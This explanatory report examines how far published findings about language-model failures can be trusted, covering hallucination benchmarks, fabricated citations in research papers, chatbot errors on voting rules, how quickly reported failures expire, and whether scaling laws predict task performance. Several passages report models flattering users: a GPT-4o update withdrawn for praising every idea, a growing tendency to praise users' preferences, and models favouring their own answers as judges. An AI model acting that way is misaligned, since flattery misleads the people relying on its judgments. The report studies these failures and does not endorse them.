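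For law, research and medicine, another language model picks out individual claims from each answer. It then searches the web, opens the cited source in full where possible, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the benchmark requires answers that don't change over time.

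The reported rate is the share of checked claims that failed, with up to 1,500 claims checked per field. It is closest to the rate over attempted questions, since a model that makes no claim adds nothing to the denominator. Programming is scored by whole answers instead, and an answer fails if it contains even one invented package, import or function, such as `pandas.read_jsonl` in the Python library pandas. The average over the four fields mixes failed claims with failed answers, so the separate rates for each field are more informative.

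| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are probably out of date. Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 a lot in research and medicine, but it made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse in law. So a company can't assume that adding web search will fix the problem in its own field.

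Search was best at preventing citations of sources that don't exist. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that models often couldn't open PDFs, the format of most research papers. A working link is therefore weak evidence that the claim beside it is true.

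HalluHard counts a correct fact as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong paper for it, so its rates are upper estimates of how often models make false statements. The grader also makes mistakes. When two people checked more than 120 claims by hand, its judgments matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. On the second question, the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. If most of the grader's errors went in one direction, a reported rate of 30% could be off by several points.

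The choice of questions has an even larger effect. Without web search, models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HalluHard, for which Fan and colleagues deliberately chose subjects with niche information. For example, half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Obscurity accounts for only part of the gap, because the two tests also apply different standards of proof, but someone who read only one of these numbers would badly misjudge the model.

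Tests with a single question per conversation can miss errors that build up over several turns. In the three fields with citations, models did worse in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer reappeared in later ones. In programming, models did better in later turns, as conversations that began with a broad request narrowed to fixing one function.

More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Answers tended to get longer and cite more sources as effort increased, which gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

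Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. Some were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up, and others were about real but little-known ones. Models declined more readily when the item was made up. A test with only invented names would be easy to write and grade, but it would make a model look more cautious than it is about obscure things that exist.

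### Fabricated references in research papers

Benchmarks measure models in isolation. In real use, a person chooses the questions, reads the answers and may correct them, so the number of fabrications that remain can be much lower. Citations are a good place to look for remaining fabrications, because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives, mostly dating from 2020 to August 2025. They searched for each title in two large research databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

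Some references still had no match, but so did some in papers written before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and publications that no database covers. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as a baseline and attribute the later increase to language models. This lets them estimate the total number of fabricated references without deciding whether any particular one is fabricated.

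| Archive | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. Their data end in August, so the total assumes that the trend continued for the rest of the year. PubMed Central contributes nearly two thirds of the August count, but they examined only a 10% sample of its recent papers and presumably scaled up the result. The total would be better reported as roughly 150,000.

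The method could overcount if ordinary referencing errors also became more common after 2022. But language models probably caused most of the increase. The timing fits, and the papers and subfields with more signs of machine-written text had more unmatched references. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation was 0.44.

The reasons to think the figure is too low are stronger. The audit counts only titles that don't exist, so it misses real papers cited for something they don't contain, which was by far the more common failure in HalluHard. It can also miss a fabricated title that several papers have already cited, because its Google Scholar check accepts consistent citations as evidence that a work exists. This check will become less reliable as fabricated references spread from paper to paper.

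The percentages in the table are shares of all references in the finished papers, so they don't measure a model's error rate. People found many of those references themselves or removed bad ones before publishing. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 cited by Zhao and colleagues, models asked directly for references fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of them. The rate varied a lot between models even early on. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%.

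How often a model invents references also depends on whether the prompt asks for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that, in 3,030 responses, none of the models gave formal citations unless asked. HalluHard requires citations in every answer, so a company whose product never asks for them will see fewer invented references than HalluHard would suggest, though the claims may still be false. Comparing models can help catch invented citations. Keeping only the citations that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, but this requires running several models and discards real works that only one of them found.

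Human checking missed most of the fabricated references. They were hard to spot because they were spread thinly over many papers. The share of papers with no match for at least half of their references barely rose, except on SSRN, where it rose by 2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past the moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after peer review. Invented citations have also reached court filings, where opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for them.

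### Chatbots on US voting rules

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on questions that real voters ask. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

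Most error rates don't separate serious mistakes from harmless ones. Here, fewer than half of the faulty answers fell into the more serious group, so a company that used only the 13.9% figure would overestimate the harm. "Outdated" answers are false statements that used to be true, so a model can give one without inventing anything. Correcting these answers requires current information. Better recall wouldn't necessarily help, since the model may be accurately recalling last year's rule.

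Error rates also varied widely around the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven chatbots got the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, adds that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. For this task, the choice of chatbot would therefore predict errors better than the question would.

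Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. The objection matters for voters who use Anthropic's own app, but the disputed figure may be more relevant to a company that builds its product on the developer interface, since it would be working without the same safeguards.

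## Checking whether a reported failure still holds

An error rate describes the version of the model that was tested. Companies replace their models every few months, so people who read about a failure often plan to use a newer model than the one that failed. For example, Tang published the BrainBench results in March 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

Research papers tend to be further behind. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days at publication, and 395 days in the 25 journal articles. In 35 of the studies, at least one tested model family already had a successor, but only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, not at random, so these figures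 may not hold for the whole field.

### The shelf-life study

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested how well such results hold up. They took 50 widely cited claims about language models and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then compared the trend line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result. For a simple error rate, this relative effect size amounts to

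$$e = \frac{\text{error rate on the trend line}}{\text{error rate in the original paper}}$$

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported, and an e of 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a claim expired if e is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Claims | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, fabricating citations, missing facts in the middle of long texts |
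| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse, invented software package names, fabrication in niche fields |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models favoring their own answers when they act as judges |

So a company that takes an old finding at face value will usually overestimate the problem, but one that assumes newer models have fixed it will be wrong more often than right, since 28 of the 50 claims haven't expired. Turner (2026) gives an example of the first mistake in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study. A journal article from April 2026 concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but it had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

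An expired failure can also still be too common to be safe. Because e is relative, a failure that first occurred 55% of the time expires when the rate falls to 11%, which would still be far too high for a law firm. The trend line also averages over models of different sizes, and Queen and Zou note that a claim can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. Someone who plans to use a small, cheap model has particular reason to be careful.

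The typical claim takes more than two years to expire, if it ever does. According to a Russian news report on the study, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), about 60% of the failures were still noticeable two years after publication. The report also gives an average time to expiry of about 16 months, but that average leaves out the claims that haven't expired, so it is too low for claims in general. The shortest-lived failure the report mentions, a habit of reasoning too long about simple arithmetic, disappeared within about six weeks.

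The 50 claims were also famous. Developers have more reason to fix widely discussed failures, so obscure ones may well last longer.

### Fabricated citations since 2023

The claim about fabricated citations comes from Walters and Wilder's 2023 test, in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still do. Turner describes the rate for the best current models as at or approaching zero.

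It matters that they used the same prompts, because the topic alone can greatly change the rate. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a test by Volk and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. Much of the difference between that figure and the original 55% could come from easier topics rather than better models.

The improvement is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of roughly 147,000 fabricated citations for 2025, since people were using older models that year. The improvement concerns only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim.

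As fabrication becomes rarer, mistakes by the checker matter more. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well language models recognize fake references without looking anything up. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the fakes but also flagged 15.4% of the real references. If it checked 1,000 references, of which 10 were fake, it would flag about 9 fakes and 152 real references, making the fabrication rate appear to be 16% instead of 1%. Adding a program that first searches bibliographic databases reduced the share of real references flagged to 3.7%, but the apparent rate would still be nearly 5%. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so it may do worse elsewhere. A person has to check the flagged references before anyone can say whether the old claim still holds.

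### Does the type of failure predict whether it lasts?

Queen and Zou describe the expired claims as mostly capability failures, such as miscounting letters or getting arithmetic wrong in other number bases. The weakened claims include what they call structural limits, such as the reversal curse, a model's failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from its training text. If the text often gives a town's name followed by its mayor's, but never the reverse, the model may be able to name the town's mayor but not the town that person runs. This is probably because such text trains the model to produce the person's name after the town's name, but not the other way round. A right answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that the model will get the reversed question right, though the problem is smaller than it used to be.

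The claims that persisted or strengthened are mostly about preferences and judgment, which may be because these are harder to train. Letter counting has a definite answer, so developers can easily generate practice questions and grade the answers automatically. It is harder to grade whether praise is deserved, and training on what users like can make flattery worse. Губайловский recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after users complained that it praised all their ideas, and that the company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate ratings.

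But the groups are too small to confirm the pattern. Five of the nine claims about reasoning expired (56%), compared with 44% of all claims. If every claim had the same 44% chance of expiring, a group of nine would include five or more expired claims about 36% of the time. The difference is similarly weak for claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters. Three of those ten claims persisted or strengthened, compared with eight of the other 40. The remaining seven judging claims weakened or expired, so "judging biases persist" would have been a bad prediction for most of them.

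Some closely related failures also had different fates:

- Fabricated citations expired, but invented package names only weakened, although both involve making up the name of something that doesn't exist.
- Models mostly stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, but their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers got stronger.
- A preference for abstracts written by AI disappeared and even reversed on the trend line, while models' preference for their own answers grew.

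The type of failure is therefore only a rough guide to what to recheck first. Loosely defined categories such as "hallucination" are too broad for a company worried about invented facts. It makes more sense for such a company to start with niche subjects and package names than with letter counting.

### Answers that change from day to day

A rerun can also mislead because the same model may answer differently on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports that many answers were reliable, but that the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*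 describes similar inconsistency among 21 chatbots asked to find retracted papers in a list of references.

Part of this comes from randomness in how models pick tokens, which repeated runs can address. If a model fails on a question in 30% of attempts, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, but ten independent runs have only about a 3% chance of all missing it.

Results may also change between sessions because the company has updated the system behind the same product name or a web search returns different pages. Kim and colleagues found that models accessed over the internet scored differently in May and September 2026, even with the same model name, the same prompt and settings meant to minimize randomness. Ten runs on one afternoon would not reveal such a change, so it is better to spread them over several days.

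### Answer keys that go out of date

The answer key can also be wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared five popular tests of factual accuracy with current facts and used eight models from different years to see how the tests' aging affected scores. A considerable portion of the questions had outdated answers, which made the scores unreliable.

Suppose a 2025 test includes the question "Who is the British prime minister?" and the answer key lists Keir Starmer. A model that correctly names Andy Burnham will be marked wrong. If 10% of the key is out of date in this way, a model that gives the current answer to 95% of the outdated questions and 95% of the rest will score about 85.5%. Its apparent error rate will be 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%, so an old failure may seem to have persisted or even grown.

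An outdated answer key can also hide errors. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and a key of the same age would mark those answers as correct. The key therefore needs to be corrected even when a model's score looks good.

### How to rerun a published test

Ideally, one would first rerun the test on the original model, to make sure that the new setup reproduces the old result. This is often impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in that study were no longer available by 17 August 2026. Many papers also don't identify the model precisely enough, and only seven of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit gave a dated version or something equally specific. A practical procedure is:

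1. Write down the original claim with its model, date and error rate. Find the exact prompts and the grading rule.
2. Update the answer key, and have a person check a sample of the grades. If the failure is now rare, have a person check every answer marked as a failure.
3. Run the original prompts unchanged on the model that will be used. If the original model is still available, run them on that too.
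4. Run each prompt at least ten times, spread over several days. Count technical errors separately from wrong answers. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 returned no usable verdict on 180 of 831 references because of such errors.
5. Add new variants of the questions, since a model may have learned the answer to a famous example. A model that can count the letters in "strawberry" may still miscount them in another word.
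6. Record the exact model version, the dates, the full prompt, the reasoning setting, any tools such as web search, and how the answers were graded. Repeat the test when any of these change.
7. Compare the new error rate with the original one to see whether the failure has faded, and with the rate the company can tolerate to decide whether that is enough.

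## Predicting failures from model scale and benchmark scores

Rerunning a test takes time and money, and nobody can do it before the model exists. It would be easier to infer failures from public figures, such as a model's size, its training compute, or its scores on well-known benchmarks. These figures describe the model as a whole, so at best they predict how often it will fail on some type of task, not which questions it will get wrong.

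### What scaling laws predict

During pretraining, developers check how much probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A token assigned a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, and one assigned 10% has a loss of 2.30. The model's pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text it hasn't trained on. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and contains the same information.

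A scaling law is a formula that predicts this average from the size of the training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a widely used version:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34, so increasing N tenfold cuts the second term by more than half. Such formulas are accurate enough for developers to forecast a large model's loss before training it.

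The forecast is for average loss over all kinds of text, which a particular weakness may hardly affect. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on noticing an unstated requirement, such as needing to have the car at the car wash. If one model gives those tokens a probability of 50% and another gives them 10%, their average losses differ by only 0.00016. The two models would look identical on a loss chart, but one would be much worse at this type of question.

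*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly argues that averaging the losses on separate tokens hides useful information. It instead trains a small neural network to forecast task scores from the individual token losses. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44% better on average than S-shaped curves fitted to the average loss.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases where it seemed impossible to predict a large model's score by extrapolating from smaller models, because scores did not rise as smoothly as the loss falls. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and nothing in those scores indicated that they would rise sharply once the model had 13 billion parameters.

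Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of credit is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of right tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
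|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct tokens rises by less than a quarter, but the number of fully correct answers rises more than eightfold. Weak models can also seem to lack an ability that they have to a small degree. A model with 60% accuracy per token gets only 0.6% of answers fully correct, so it is slightly more likely than not to get none right on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked much smoother.

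The failures are still real. A user who needs a phone number or the name of a software package can't do much with one that is 90% right, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to count failures. The reply matters mainly for forecasting, because it suggests predicting the accuracy per token first and then converting it to accuracy on whole answers. However, the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast is 0.97 and the true value is 0.93, the company will expect 74% of answers to be right and get 48%.

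The table doesn't apply directly to the many everyday questions that have short answers, but a smooth measure can still help. In the car wash tests by Li and colleagues, the models' preference between walking and driving shifted gradually with distance, while the answer flipped at one point. Someone who saw only the answers would have had no warning of the flip.

Scoring rules don't explain every jump, though. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it.

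### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Early attempts to predict task scores used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on records of models' scores on these tasks, using details such as each model's family and size. On records held out at random, it reached an R² above 0.95. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 when the squared errors are as large as those from always guessing the average score, and negative when they are larger. The random split makes the result less impressive, because the predictor had other scores for the same models and the same tasks. A company considering a new model for a new task would have no scores for either.

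Owen (2024) tried to solve a harder problem in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, forecasting the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, but about 18 points for individual tasks. If the forecast failure rate on a task is 20%, an error of 18 points means the real rate is 2% or 38%.

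*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) removes the need to know how developers trained a model. It finds that a few underlying factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores across dozens of public models, and uses those factors to predict scores on more complex tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents and compares six methods. Some predict a score directly from computing power or release date, and others first predict an intermediate measure, such as the main factor behind a model's scores on many benchmarks.

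These results left it unclear how many tasks follow a predictable trend at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether each score followed a curve of the form

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where x is the loss on held-out text, y is the task score, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks (39%) fitted well. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved at predicting text, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated a lot or showed no trend.

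The trend for a single task could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and a different setup. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but one collection seemed much better than the other when they measured it on code.

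The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments with fairly small models, so it may not hold elsewhere. Some tasks may have looked trendless only because the models were too similar. This happened with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where a trend appeared once the comparison included a wider range of models. Loss also works much better as a predictor when the models share the same pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that such models have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size and design. A developer who varies one training recipe can meet this condition, but a customer comparing models from different companies can't, and usually doesn't know what the training data was.

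Benchmark scores also have a floor and a ceiling, so a straight line drawn through past scores will eventually mispredict new ones. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% from random guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't legitimately go much above 93%. Near the ceiling, a small difference between two models may reflect faulty questions more than ability.

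### When larger models were less truthful

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is the best-known benchmark on which larger models scored worse. Its 817 questions are written to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a similar model with 125 million.

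A plausible reason is that if a misconception is common in the training text, a model that predicts text better will also be better at reproducing it. In that case, a lower loss directly causes more false answers.

The test's design probably made the trend look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and smaller models gave more uninformative answers. Lin and colleagues had also removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right, which made the test especially hard for that model. This filtering can't fully explain why GPT-J, which comes from a different developer, showed the same pattern.

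The trend didn't last. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from about 33% for the 7-billion-parameter model to about 50% for the 70-billion-parameter one. This measure excludes truthful but uninformative answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the original one. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the test after pretraining but improved a lot after post-training. Extending the original trend would therefore have predicted the wrong direction, and no formula based on size alone could have predicted how much post-training would help. A model that becomes more truthful on average can still be very confident in its remaining errors.

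### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Until recently, outsiders couldn't check how well loss tracks the abilities of leading models, because companies kept the figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He proposes that companies use perplexity as a common measure of progress and agree on limits based partly on it.

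Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led a 2020 paper that made scaling laws well known. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds with Anthropic's own figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as coding and solving science problems.

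机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the numbers. The capability score below is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
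| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Claude losses aren't comparable because each company uses its own text and units. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower in capability, so anyone choosing between them by loss would have picked the weaker model.

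According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. A model with a low loss is therefore unlikely to be weak overall, but one with a higher loss may still be strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the text.

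Among Anthropic's more recent models, loss has at least fallen as capability has risen. From Claude Fable 5 through Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 179.4, with each model improving on the previous one on both measures. But the gain in capability for a given fall in loss varied. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while the loss fell by 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained 2 points over Opus 5.5 while the loss fell by 0.006.

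OpenAI's recent data show a similar mismatch. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up as much, according to 机器之心's summary of that analysis. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase. The choice of text mattered a lot in the experiments by Lourie and colleagues, so progress on code is weak evidence about how well models answer questions on errands or the birthdays of little-known scholars.

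The amount of computing used to train a model is an even worse guide to its failures. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. Epoch AI adds that different training methods produce different amounts of capability from the same amount of computing. A customer who knew the exact total would still need to know how the developer divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

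Users also need to know how often a model gives false answers, which even an accurate capability score would leave out. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave about four times as many false answers, because it abstained much less often. Larsen and colleagues list a related problem with perplexity, its "detachment from actionable evaluations", which Pachocki concedes.

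### Do commonsense benchmarks predict other tasks?

If model size and loss don't predict performance on particular tasks well, scores on a related benchmark might do better. Companies often choose models this way, assuming that a model with a high commonsense score will also do well on other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans tested this assumption on 23 models from six families in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026).

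Gevers and Daelemans started with WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, the older multiple-choice tests described earlier, and added a revised version of each. The revisions, one of which they had helped to write, remove flawed questions or reword the originals. They then tested how well the scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge. For comparison, they also ran three control tests that don't focus on common sense, covering grammar, difficult science questions, and a mix of mathematics and formal logic.

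In every test, the answer option whose words had the highest average log-probability under a model counted as that model's choice. This method treats all models alike and avoids randomness, but the models never write an answer or reason step by step.

The revised benchmarks were no better at prediction. Three of them ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande, which was worse at predicting one of the tasks. Gevers and Daelemans measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with a task about false beliefs was 0.88 for WinoGrande and 0.35 for WinoWhat. Removing bad questions may make a benchmark fairer without making it more useful for choosing a model.

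Rankings on the commonsense benchmarks often didn't carry over to the other tasks. A model's position typically moved by about six places out of 23. Two random rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places, so on a typical task the benchmarks predicted the order only modestly better than chance. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on another task usually had one model in common or none. On the implicature task, which tests whether a model understands what a speaker implies without saying it, some of the correlations with the benchmarks were negative.

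A positive correlation could also simply mean that some models are better at everything. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for each model's size, family and scores on the control tests, and none of the correlations remained statistically significant. The benchmarks may still measure something specific, since some of the adjusted correlations were large and 23 models are few for an analysis with so many adjustments.

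The study came closest to a real decision when it predicted the scores of unfamiliar models. It fitted a statistical model to five of the six model families, used it to predict the scores of every model in the remaining family, and repeated this for each family in turn. It compared predictions based only on model size and control tests with predictions that also used the commonsense scores. Besides accuracy, it used macro-F1, which weights every answer category equally and so penalizes a model for always picking the most common one.

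| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Could commonsense scores help predict results for a new family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone with mistaken information believes | about 192 | Yes: R² 0.48 for accuracy, 0.27 for macro-F1 |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events is plausible | about 100 | Yes: 0.45 and 0.40 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | Slightly: 0.24 and 0.08 |
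| Implicature | What a speaker implies | about 121 | Only for macro-F1 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 | Only for macro-F1 |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | For accuracy, the only measure used |
| CEI | What a speaker feels or intends | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | Which type of sarcasm a speaker is using | about 100 | No |

For False Beliefs, size and control scores alone predicted accuracy worse than guessing the average for every model (R² of about −0.28). Adding commonsense scores raised R² to 0.48. On TRIP, it raised R² from about 0.04 to 0.45. The commonsense benchmarks therefore add some useful information beyond size and general ability. Even with an R² of 0.48, the typical error is about 72% as large as that from guessing the average. These figures are the best among several combinations of benchmarks, so a company that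 had to choose a combination in advance should expect somewhat less accurate predictions.

Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks. In both tasks, the model has to pick the option that fits a person's beliefs or a sequence of physical changes. A benchmark's stated subject, however, was a poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Across all the tests, benchmarks correlated less with tasks on the same subject than with tasks on different subjects. If Social IQA, for example, measured a separate social ability, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones.

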